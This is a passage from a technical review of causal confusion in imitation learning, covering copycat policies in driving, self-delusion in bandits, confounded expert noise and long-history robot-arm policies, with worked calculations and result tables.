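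The third remedy, past-action leakage regularisation, has the same aim as the target-conditioned adversary but doesn't use an adversary. In *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (2023), Seo, Hwang and colleagues used a statistic that estimates how strongly the features and the previous action depend on each other given the next action. They calculated it directly from each batch of examples and added it to the training error as a penalty. This avoids training two networks against each other, which is often unstable.

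In Walker2d with two observations, the penalty raised the score from 53.0 to 79.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. The earlier remedies, rerun in the same study, had the following average scores.

| Method | Walker2d, two observations | CARLA lane task, three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| Target-conditioned adversary | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| Keyframe weighting | 50.0 | 66.6 |
| Residual action prediction | 15.8 | 25.3 |
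| Past-action leakage regularisation | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Residual action prediction, the best method in the 2022 driving tests, is by far the worst here. The set-up may partly explain the difference, since Seo and colleagues fed the driving policies features from an image network that they did not train further. A large gain from one of these remedies in one set of tasks is weak evidence that it will help in another. Seo and colleagues' own method also needs a suitable penalty strength, which they chose using the policies' scores in rollouts. They leave open how to choose it from recordings alone.

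### The problem in driving

Driving teams ran into the problem before it had this name. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner for the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of real driving. Its input was a map-like view from above, with a trail of dots showing the car's positions over the past eight seconds. Human drivers slow down before they reach a stop sign, so the trail already shows the car slowing during most of the recorded approach. A network could learn to stop only when the trail shows a slowdown. When that network drove the car itself, nothing would start the slowdown, and the car would drive past the sign.

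Bansal and colleagues addressed this with past-motion dropout, which erased the trail of the car's past positions in half of the training examples and left only its current position, so that the network had to use the rest of the scene. They tested the final planner in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly in all of them. But all five versions they compared used the dropout, so its separate effect is unknown.

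When Chuang and colleagues tried a similar dropout on camera frames, successful runs in dense traffic rose only from 34.1 to 35.6 out of 100. One likely reason is that ChauffeurNet keeps the car's own past in a separate picture, which the program can erase without losing the movement of other vehicles, whereas past camera frames contain both.

In the ChauffeurNet study, accuracy on recordings also poorly predicted how well a model drove. On 10,000 recorded examples, the basic cloned model predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the final model, whose training also included artificially disturbed paths and penalties for collisions. In simulation, however, the basic model hit a parked car in about half of the trials, compared with 10 per cent for the final model.

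A year later, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) described the "inertia problem". Its policy received one camera image, a route instruction and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary at the next step, so low speed predicts no throttle. A policy that relies on this correlation has trouble moving off after a stop. This can happen without past frames because the speed reading carries enough information about the last command.

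Training on more recordings did not reliably help. In an empty, unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4 per cent of runs, and one trained on 100 hours in 42 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the make-up of the data, in which ordinary driving and waiting accumulate faster than the varied situations that would provide evidence against the proxy. The size of the increase should be treated with caution, because retraining the same network with another random seed could change its results considerably. In the same new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13 to 8 per cent. But in a separate comparison, averaged over four training runs for each amount of data, failures from inertia also increased as the data grew.

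They tried to weaken the proxy by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to learn visual signs of whether a car should be moving, such as a clear road or the state of a traffic light. In the empty new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent. With regular traffic it rose only from 54 to 56 per cent, and some cars still failed to restart.

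These driving results from 2018 to 2022 and the 2020 MuJoCo comparison are now historical. They come from small networks and, apart from ChauffeurNet's runs on a real car, from simple simulations. Their tests and explanations remain useful, but their success rates are weak evidence of how current vehicles perform.

*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) uses real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo to test whether a learned planner can do something other than continue the recorded path. The planner, MTR, receives one second of history and predicts several possible paths. In 3,888 scenes, it reached the recorded car's destination in 51 per cent of runs. Zhou and colleagues then kept the same first second but added other destinations, which the car could reach by turning, changing lane or going straight on. Over the resulting 9,096 tests, the share of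 runs that reached the destination fell to 21 per cent.

That fall overstates the evidence for copying. MTR's inputs are past movements and the map, so it cannot tell which destination a test requires. A run counts as "stuck" if the planner doesn't arrive, collide or leave the road, so driving safely to the usual destination instead of the required one also counts as stuck. A fairer version of the test picks, at each step, the planner's predicted path, out of six, that ends nearest the required destination. Completion was then 31 per cent, which suggests that the predictions often contained no workable route to the less usual destinations. Some of those destinations may also have been harder to reach.

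Zhou and colleagues also used MTR's features in a reinforcement learning policy that received the destination and a reward for approaching it. Completion rose to 50 per cent, but collisions rose from 16 to 22 per cent of runs and road departures from 9 to 27 per cent. Because the new policy was given the destination, its higher completion rate does not show how much of MTR's failure came from copying.

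## Agents that take their own actions as evidence

A copycat policy at a traffic light could have used the light, because the camera recorded it. In other tasks, the expert acted on information missing from the recordings. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for invisible ice on the road. A car trained on their recordings can use its recent speed but not the forecast. In the recordings, a high speed over the last minute is good evidence that there is no ice. When the car drives itself, it may infer from its own high speed that there is no ice, and keep going fast.

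The speed is evidence about ice when a driver who knew the forecast chose it, but not when the car chose it without a forecast. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term self-delusion for a model's error of treating an action it generated itself as evidence about the world. Ice is a true confounder here because it affects both the driver's speed and the way the car handles, and the recordings do not contain it. Spencer and colleagues could not find such a confounder in the experiments with the previous action.

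### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and let a be the number of the box opened. A model learns from many of the expert's games without seeing θ.

The model can predict the expert perfectly well. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

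P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

where the 1 and the 0 are the expert's probabilities of opening box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The prize is certainly in the box that the expert opened.

Now the model plays the game itself. It has no information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then applies the same formula, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the real chance is one half. It would have become equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one.

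The mistake is in the 1 and the 0, which describe somebody who knows θ. The model chose without knowing θ, so it had the same probability q of opening box 1 wherever the prize was. With q in both places,

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½.

Choosing a box does not change the belief about where the prize is; only the box's contents can. If a frog is inside, the prize must be in the other box.

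Applying this correction requires knowing what causes what, and no number of the expert's recorded games can show that. The games would look the same if somebody put the prize into whichever box the player opened. In that case, opening box 1 would guarantee a prize, and the first formula would be right for the model's own choices too.

### Five arms and an unreliable signal

A deluded model is wrong only once in a game with one choice. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens over many choices, using a problem from Ortega and colleagues. The learner faces K levers, or "arms", one of which is correct for the whole episode. Each pull produces a plus if the arm is correct and a minus if it is not, but the signal is reversed with probability ε_obs. The expert knows the correct arm c and pulls it with probability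 1 − ε_exp, and otherwise pulls one of the others at random. The learner sees the pulls and signals but never c.

The learner imitates the expert by weighing what the expert would do for each possible c by its current belief in that c. Swamy and colleagues give two formulas for this belief after a history hₜ. An off-policy method, such as behavioural cloning, learns only from the expert's runs and so treats every past action as the expert's:

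p_off(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) p(s₁) ∏ π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ) P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c).

An on-policy method, such as DAgger, treats past actions as interventions:

p_on(c | hₜ) ∝ p(c) p(s₁) ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, c).

Both products run over the steps before t. In the bandit, the last factor is the probability of the signal. The formulas differ only in π_E(aᵢ | c, sᵢ), the expert's probability of taking the recorded action.

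Suppose there are five arms, the expert errs 10 per cent of the time and the signal is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The learner starts with a 20 per cent belief in each arm, pulls one, and gets a minus. The figures in the table are calculated from the paper's formulas, and the paper does not report them.

| | Pull read as the expert's | Pull read as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the pulled arm | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 |
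| Weight of each other arm | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.8 |
| New belief in the pulled arm | 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69% | 0.2 / 3.4 ≈ 6% |
| Probability of pulling it again | 63% | 8% |

The signal was probably right, but the off-policy learner still becomes more than three times as confident in the arm as before. If it pulled the same arm again and received a second minus, its belief would rise to 95 per cent.

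### When the learner latches

Whether feedback can ever correct such a learner depends on the two error rates. Suppose it keeps pulling one wrong arm, and compare its belief in that arm with its belief in the correct one. Each pull, read as the expert's, raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong arm by

log[(1 − ε_exp)(K − 1) / ε_exp].

A minus lowers it by log[(1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs], and a false plus raises it by the same amount. Minuses arrive with probability 1 − ε_obs, so the average reduction per pull is

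(1 − 2ε_obs) · log[(1 − ε_obs) / ε_obs].

If the first quantity is larger, each repetition of the mistake strengthens the belief on average, and the learner latches. If the second is larger, the feedback eventually moves it to another arm.

With five arms and an expert error of 10 per cent, the first quantity is log 36, or 3.58 in natural logarithms. The second is only 0.83 when the signal is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but rises to 3.27 at 3 per cent and 3.74 at 2 per cent, overtaking the first at about 2.3 per cent. A learner can therefore recover from a bad start if its signal is right 98 per cent of the time, but usually can't at 97 per cent. These figures are again calculations from the paper's formulas, and they assume that the learner pulls no other arm in the meantime. Occasional pulls of other arms raise the 2.3 per cent threshold a little.

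A less reliable expert makes latching less likely. If the expert errs 40 per cent of the time, the switch to latching occurs at a feedback noise of almost 10 per cent. If the expert errs 80 per cent of the time, which with five arms means choosing at random, its actions carry no information about c and the two formulas agree. A learner that imitates a perfect expert latches at any feedback noise above zero. Vuorio and colleagues mapped the same trade-off for a range of experts and environments, and found that the policy that treats its own actions as evidence matched the expert only where the expert was more random than the environment.

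Ortega and colleagues describe two cases in which the delusion is absent or minor. It does not arise without a hidden variable, because once θ is known, conditioning on an action and intervening on it lead to the same predictions. It also has little effect where observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable, which they expect in many practical domains. But by the calculation above, observations have to be informative compared with the expert's actions, and a signal that is right 97 per cent of the time can still be too weak.

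Swamy and colleagues ran the bandit with five arms for 2,000 steps, over 100 trials, at many combinations of the two error rates. The on-policy learner matched the expert everywhere except where the signal was wrong exactly half the time and so carried no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some regions and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. In one of the failing cases, it repeated its first arm throughout and was right in about a fifth of episodes, the rate expected from random guessing. These runs confirm the formulas but don't test training, because both learners were programs that applied Bayes' rule directly.

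Vuorio and colleagues trained a recurrent network by ordinary behavioural cloning on a similar bandit, where the expert chose the best arm 60 per cent of the time. They generated new demonstrations for every update, so training data was never scarce. The network learned almost exactly the policy that results from treating past actions as the expert's, and in its own rollouts it did much worse than the expert.

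Researchers disagree about whether this is a form of distribution shift. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, argues that it is, because a learner without the hidden information must start badly and then meets histories full of its own mistakes. Vuorio and colleagues consider it a separate problem from the one DAgger was designed to solve. The bandit example supports them on one point. Because the expert sometimes errs, any sequence of pulls and signals can occur in the demonstrations, so no history is new to the learner. But the right response to a history depends on who chose the actions in it. After one pull and one minus, the expert in the recordings pulls the same arm again 63 per cent of the time. If the learner made that first pull and the expert then took over, the expert would pull the same arm again 8 per cent of the time. Better coverage of histories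 would therefore not correct the learner, although it would help a copycat policy.

### Asking the expert about the learner's history

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts what the expert would do next and draws its own action from that prediction. The environment responds to the learner's action, which goes into the history. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals what they would have done, and the learner receives a penalty of

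−log P(expert's action | history).

Training penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever action the learner itself took. The expert's action is not used again in the run. Training on observations uses ordinary, or "factual", teaching, in which the learner predicts what the environment will return and is penalised based on what it did return.

This works because the learner chose the actions in these histories without seeing θ, so the actions carry no information about it. In the bandit, arm 1 is correct in only 6 per cent of the training histories in which the learner pulled arm 1 and got a minus. The expert names arm 1 in about 8 per cent of those histories, and a network trained on the expert's answers learns to give arm 1 that probability. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible learner converges on P(aₜ | do(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),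 the probability of the expert's action given the observations, with past actions treated as interventions.

The procedure is close to DAgger in practice, but the reason for querying the expert is different. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when there is a hidden variable, cloning's error remains no matter how good the model is or how much data it has.

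In their continuous-control experiments, Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on two simulated robots. The expert knew the HalfCheetah's target speed, but the learner saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly. The Ant's target speed was hidden for the first 200 steps and then revealed. Each learner used either the current state alone or the last five states and four actions. Adding the history lowered the average reward of the cloned policies on both robots. DAgger's reward did not fall sharply, and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually became more accurate with the history than without it.

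Comparing each method with and without history is more reliable than comparing DAgger with cloning, because DAgger also learned from 180 additional expert-labelled runs on the HalfCheetah and 225 on the Ant, while cloning had only the original 25. Each result is an average over just four training runs.

### What on-policy training needs

An on-policy learner can match the expert in the long run only if the observations eventually reveal the hidden variable. This condition, called identifiability, fails in the bandit when the signal is wrong exactly half the time. The learner must also try enough different actions to get the evidence. In their proof for the bandit, Swamy and colleagues assume that the learner sometimes pulls an arm it did not intend to.

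The other requirement is recoverability, meaning that mistakes must be reversible, as in DAgger's guarantee. Pulling a wrong arm wastes only one turn, but a car that slides into a ditch can't recover, even though the slide reveals the hidden variable, ice. Let H bound the harm from a single mistake, as u did in that guarantee, and let ε_on(∞) be the error that remains late in the learner's own runs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average gap per step between learner and expert is at most ε_on(∞)·H in the long run. If the late error falls to zero, so does the gap, regardless of early mistakes.

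For cloning, the corresponding bound is the sum of the errors over the entire run. They use the example of a cliff to show that this sum can matter even when the error approaches zero. Suppose the learner walks off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 99/100, which is 1 in 100.

Recent work on language models shows what happens without identifiability. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer, and a copy that is also given the reference solution provides a target for each next word. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on partial answers that had gone wrong. The copy reached the right answer from 77 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent for the model itself. But the model is not given the solution, so the best it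 can learn is the average of the copy's predictions over the solutions that might apply. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that further training cannot remove the remaining difference between the model's predictions and the copy's, which equals the information that the copy's next word carries about the hidden solution.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. In its example, a student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if all of them are the same. The teacher knows the student's last bit in advance and recommends it at every position, so a string written by the teacher always succeeds. But given only what the student has written so far, the recommended bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so training doesn't change how the student writes. With ten bits, the student still succeeds in an average of one in 512 attempts.

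Ordinary cloning would do better here. A student that imitated the teacher's finished strings would write its first bit at random and then repeat it. It would succeed every time, because either bit works in this task as long as the student repeats it. Latching does harm when the first choice has to match a hidden fact, and on-policy training has an advantage only if the learner can discover that fact. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, makes the similar point that a teacher's extra information helps a student that can recover it from its own observations and can harm one that cannot.

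### Learning from recordings alone

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions, and Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings cannot replace one. Suppose the learner picks arm 3 where the recorded expert picked arm 1. The recording does not show what would have followed arm 3, so the learner cannot use the rest of it. Another recording that begins with arm 3 does not help either, because a different arm may have been correct in it. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues left open the question of how to learn from recordings alone and concluded that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

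Vuorio and colleagues prove that one set of assumptions is enough: the hidden variable stays the same throughout each recording, and every combination of state and action recurs indefinitely. A single long recording of the bandit then shows which arm earns the most pluses and is therefore correct. A learner with many such recordings can separately estimate how the expert acts and how the environment responds for each value of the hidden variable. In its own runs, it can then treat only the environment's responses as evidence about that variable.

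Few real recordings are that complete, so the practical method lets the learner explore. A network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds to the learner's own actions. The method then applies this network to the expert's recordings and trains a policy to imitate the expert, with the inferred variable as an extra input. It doesn't require querying the expert, but the learner must be able to act in the environment or a simulator.

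They tested this on three simulated tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, and an Ant with a hidden destination. The method clearly outperformed plain cloning, matched DAgger in two of the tasks, and came close to it in the Ant task. They also tried GAIL, an on-policy method that trains the learner until a second network can't distinguish its runs from the expert's. Such methods can in theory solve the problem without querying an expert, but GAIL did better than cloning only in the lunar lander task, even with four times the other methods' data per training step.

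### Noise in the expert's own actions

A hidden variable can also mislead an imitator even when it gives the expert no advantage. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The recordings contain the drone's actual movements, including swerves the pilot did not intend. A gust that has pushed the drone to the left is often still pushing it, so in the recordings a drone on the left tends to move further left. The wind is a confounder because it affects both the drone's position and its recorded action.

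They model a gust that lasts for two steps as

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁,

where π_E(sₜ) is the action the pilot intended and u is the noise. Consider a simplified drone whose distance from its course, s, changes by a at each step, and a pilot who steers back by ks. If the gusts are independent and equally strong on average, the recorded action at distance s averages −(k/2)s instead of −ks. Even with unlimited recordings, a cloned policy would correct its course half as strongly as the pilot did. In the same wind, the variance of its distance from the course would be twice the pilot's. This is a calculation from their noise model, not one of their experiments.

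Their solution uses an instrument, a variable that influences the position but is unrelated to the noise. The previous position, sₜ₋₁, qualifies because the gust uₜ₋₁ had not yet moved the drone. The method compares the average action that follows each previous position with the average current position that follows it, which cancels the effect of the gust. For the simplified drone, this recovers the pilot's −ks exactly. Of the method's two versions, DoubIL needs a simulator and ResiduIL needs only recordings. Both imitated the expert better than cloning did in a lunar lander, a HalfCheetah and an Ant with artificial noise. A large difference between the cloned and corrected policies is also a sign that the recordings contain such noise. However, the longer a gust lasts, the older the position used as the instrument must be, and the less information it gives about the current position.

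Both kinds of hidden variable can occur together. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. The people who set the prices know about seasonal demand, which the data omit, but not about changes in operating costs, which also affect the final price. An imitator needs the history to infer demand, but the same history is correlated with the noise from costs. In their simulation, cloning did about as badly with a history as without one, and was close to random in both cases. Their method uses only the part of the history that is too old to share the current noise. It did best when the noise was brief, but when the noise lasted 20 steps it was little better than ResiduIL, which doesn't try to infer demand. It also requires an upper limit on how long the noise lasts,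 which they say the data generally can't confirm.

Newer methods handle longer tasks but require more knowledge from the designer. In the main example in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a simulated ant crosses a maze in a hidden wind that also disturbs its compass. The compass reading predicts the expert's turns in the recordings, but a policy that relies on it steers into walls when the wind changes. Standard imitation methods almost never reached the goal. Cloning without the compass achieved 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71 per cent in a large one, but only 31 per cent with a humanoid robot that needed more than 1,000 steps. Two new methods, which also learn from their own attempts, averaged about 90 per cent across all the tasks. The designer has to supply these methods with a diagram of which variables influence which,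 because they use it to determine that the compass should be left out.

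## Robot arms trained on long histories

Cloned policies for robot arms are now much larger than the networks in the driving and MuJoCo experiments, and they produce their actions differently, but a long history can still make them worse. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They find that most use only the current observation, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because policies can learn spurious proxies from them.

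Two recent studies tried to give robot arms a memory and reached different conclusions about what goes wrong. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, concluded that modern policies use their past actions too little. Sobol Mark and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations contain too few of the histories a robot can produce.

Both studies use action chunks. An action chunk is a short sequence of future actions that a policy predicts from one observation, and the robot carries out all or part of it before the policy looks again. If an arm receives 50 commands a second and carries out whole chunks of 50, its policy makes one decision a second. Nearly every large robot policy of recent years works this way, according to Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance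 in Robotic Control?*

Both also use diffusion policies, which produce a chunk of actions by removing noise. During training, the network sees the observations and a chunk of the expert's actions with random noise added, and learns to predict that noise. In a rollout, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable chunk remains. An older regression policy gives a single answer and is trained to minimise squared error. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a cup and half around the right, the regression policy learns to take the average path, which runs into the cup, while a diffusion policy can pick one side.

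### Too little dependence on the past

Torne and colleagues turned Wen and colleagues' test for copying into a ratio:

predictability ratio = ε_expert / ε_policy.

Each ε is the error of a small network that predicts the next action from earlier actions, measured on held-out demonstrations for the expert and on rollouts for the policy. If the error is 0.02 for the expert and 0.01 for the policy, the ratio is 2, and the policy depends on its past actions more than the expert does. If the policy's error is instead 0.2, the ratio is 0.1, and the policy depends on them less.

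In three simulated arm tasks, regression policies with long histories had ratios above 1, as the copycat explanation predicts. Diffusion policies had ratios between about 0.01 and 0.1. Torne and colleagues interpret these low ratios as a failure to learn how past and future actions are related. But the ratio is computed from rollouts, and an arm that has begun to fumble moves erratically, which makes its actions hard to predict however much its policy uses the history. A low ratio therefore can't show whether the policy ignored the past or the arm was fumbling after a mistake.

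Their remedy, past-token prediction, trains the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones. From the observations of the last k steps, the policy outputs

(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ),

and training penalises errors anywhere in the sequence. This is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' adversary, which penalised features that revealed the previous action. With 16 past actions in the target, the diffusion policies depended on their past about as much as the expert did. Simply adding the past 16 actions to the input did not have the same benefit, so the policies had not been failing for lack of information.

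Long histories of images need a great deal of computer memory, so Torne and colleagues train in three stages:

1. The image encoder trains with only a couple of frames of history.
2. The program freezes the encoder and stores its features for every frame of the demonstrations.
3. The part that produces actions trains on long sequences of stored features, with past-token prediction.

This matched ordinary training in a fifth of the time. In a task where the arm pushes a T-shaped block into place, using past-token prediction only in the last stage worked as well as using it throughout.

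The reconstructed actions have another use in a rollout, where the program knows what the robot really did. It can sample several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose reconstructed past is closest to the record, meaning the one with the smallest

Σ ‖â_τ − a_τ‖², summed over the past steps τ = t − k, …, t − 1.

Torne and colleagues report that choosing among five candidates raised success by about 5 per cent in three difficult tasks. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain. Successes rose from 175 to 176 in 200 runs of one task and from 188 to 190 in another.

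Past-token prediction itself made a far larger difference in the simulations. Four of the six tasks came from existing benchmarks, and the other two need memory. In "block return", an arm moves a block to the centre and then puts it back where it was. "Long square" is an extended version of a task with a square piece and pegs. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the benchmark tasks averaged.

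| Policy | Four benchmark tasks | Block return | Long square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no long history | 64 | 28 | 12 |
| Diffusion, history | 19 | 20 | 3 |
| Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | 73 | 98 | 93 |
| Regression, no long history | 36 | 43 | 0 |
| Regression, history | 50 | 100 | 89 |
| Regression, history and past-token prediction | 55 | 99 | 90 |

The regression rows show that these older policies, given a plain history and no auxiliary task, solved both memory tasks almost as well as the best diffusion policy. Torne and colleagues measured the ratio on other tasks, but if regression policies also over-repeat their actions here, the repetition did little harm. The collapse in the second row is therefore specific to this diffusion policy and cannot be a general effect of long histories.

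On real robots, the method averaged 70 per cent over four memory tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops or replacing one mug with another. Policies without a long history averaged 15 per cent and tended to make wrong decisions, such as miscounting the scoops. Policies with a history but no past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four tasks. The history made their movements worse, so they typically failed by grasping badly or placing objects inaccurately before memory could make a difference.

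### Histories that no demonstration covers

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested their explanation, poor coverage of the possible histories, on simulated tasks that require memory. In the ingredient task, which stands in for the sugar in the coffee, the arm drops two lemons into a bowl and then presses a button. Each lemon vanishes when it touches the bowl, and the table starts with between six and ten lemons, so neither the bowl nor the table shows how many the arm has dropped.

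In the fixed-password task, the arm enters 1112134 on a grid of nine buttons whose positions change in every run. The arm must remember more than the last digit, because the digit after a 1 may be 1, 2 or 3. The score is the share of the seven digits it enters correctly, so a score of 55 per cent does not mean that the arm entered the whole password in 55 per cent of runs.

A diffusion policy with a plain history scored 55.5 per cent on the password task, which was well above zero but well below the score of a policy that received the true number of buttons pressed. To see what the policy had learned, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the number of buttons pressed from the policy's internal features. The classifier did well on held-out expert runs. On the policy's own rollouts, its error was 7.2 times as high if the policy had trained on chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9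 times as high with chunks of 50.

Short chunks also lowered the score sharply, but they hardly affected the policy that received the true count, so they seem to harm the use of history more than the movements. A policy trained on chunks of 50 that carried out only 10 actions at a time still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10, so part of the benefit must come from learning to predict longer chunks. This is probably because the arm's last movement is a good guide to its next few actions, whichever button comes next. Over a longer chunk, the arm reaches the button, so the network has to know which button it is to predict the actions.

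Chunks also help policies that have no history, for other reasons. Lazzati and colleagues compared them with "delayed" policies, which choose one action at each step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 69 per cent of the time, chunked policies 89 per cent and delayed policies 94 per cent. People often pause before changing direction, for example when they have just gripped a drawer handle. An image taken during the pause does not show how long the pause has lasted, but an observation from before it is a better guide to when it will end. On the hardest precision task in the study, delayed policies achieved only about half the gain that chunked policies did.

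Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking improved the learned features only for the first few actions of each chunk. This does not contradict the password result, because their policies had no history in which to find a proxy. In the password task, chunking is a partial remedy at best, because even with 50-action chunks the policy often loses count in its own runs.

### Training the encoder on the right answer

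Since the features lose the count, Sobol Mark and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that trained the encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, using labels from the simulator. Accuracy improved on held-out expert runs, but on rollouts it fell from 86 to 18 per cent, hardly better than guessing among seven possible counts. The password score fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent.

This counts against auxiliary losses, which are supposed to work by making the features contain what the policy needs. Here the loss trained the features to contain the count, which the policy needed, and the result was worse. The labels come from expert runs, in which other quantities, such as elapsed time, rise with the count. Any feature that tracks the count in those runs reduces the loss, even if it will stop tracking the count when the robot hesitates or misses a button.

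However, the experiment tested only one loss on one task. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that past-token prediction did not cause this damage in the password tasks. They suggest that it leads to less overfitting because it is a weaker signal.

Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a newer and more serious counterexample in *Workspace Models*. They use a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to pick out the important moments in each demonstration. They then train an encoder to compress the whole history into features from which a second network can reconstruct small image patches from those moments, and freeze the encoder before training the policy. The resulting policies did better than policies given a plain history and a version of Sobol Mark and colleagues' remedy. The choice of target may matter, since a picture of a past event is harder to guess from elapsed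 time than a number is.

### Keeping only the events that matter

That remedy, called Big Picture Policies, leaves the loss alone and shrinks the set of histories. The policy receives the current observation and a few keyframes, which are past frames that show an important event. A detector φ gives 1 if a frame shows the event and 0 if not, and the program keeps the frames where the answer changes from 0 to 1:

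K = {t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0}.

In the coffee task, the event would be sugar dropping into the cup. A robot that misses three times between its two spoonfuls would then have two keyframes, just like an expert who never misses, and its input would not include the misses.

On the real robot, the detector is a vision-language model that compares the latest wrist-camera images with those from a second earlier. It takes three to five seconds to return a result, so training hides each keyframe from the policy for the first three seconds after it occurs to prepare the policy for the delay.

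Sobol Mark and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on four tasks. It had to search six drawers for keys, move two handfuls of marshmallows and press a button, swap two mugs, and sort a stack of three pieces and then restack them in their original order.

| Policy | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle (partial score) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
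| Plain history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Big Picture Policies | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The paper's headline gain of 70 per cent is relative and amounts to 22 percentage points. Scores in the puzzle column include credit for each piece in the right place. Each of the two leading methods completed the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 runs. The drawer result also comes from 18 runs, so 33.3 per cent means six successes.

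The results for individual tasks are more informative than the average. Past-token prediction did well where past movements reveal the stage of the task, as in the puzzle. It did not help in the drawer search, where the arm pulls away the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to grasp the keys. Even a perfect reconstruction of that movement is not enough to determine whether the arm should move on. The marshmallow task has the same ambiguity, because the arm leaves the pile the same way whether its gripper is empty or full.

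Big Picture Policies can only remember events that a person has named. Each task has its own handwritten question for the vision-language model, and these questions can easily reintroduce a proxy. In the marshmallow task, the model should answer yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. This describes a movement, so it also fits a drop with nothing in the gripper. Sobol Mark and colleagues report that the detector sometimes counted an empty drop as a handful, and the robot then pressed the button too early. The robot that counted scooping movements would have made the same mistake.

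Even when the program supplied the right keyframe in the mug task, success rose only from 60 to 70 per cent, so perfect detection would not have prevented every failure. The researchers suggest that language models could write the questions for new tasks. The method in *Workspace Models* needs no keyframe detector while the robot is working, but it also depends on task-specific questions, which a person writes before training.

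### Weighing the two explanations

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different policies. Torne and colleagues' plain-history policy collapsed, but it had a frozen encoder, predicted 16 future actions and carried out eight. Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the encoder on all the frames together and used chunks of 50 actions. When they froze the encoder, the password score fell from 55.5 to 43.5 per cent, and shorter chunks also lowered it. If the two robots' control rates are comparable, Torne and colleagues' baseline had both disadvantages. The "past-token prediction" in the table above is also not quite the method Torne and colleagues proposed, because it trained its encoder jointly.

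They also measured different things, since the predictability ratio describes a policy's actions and the classifier tests what its features contain. A policy could encode the correct count and still move erratically, or it could move as smoothly as the expert but towards the wrong button.

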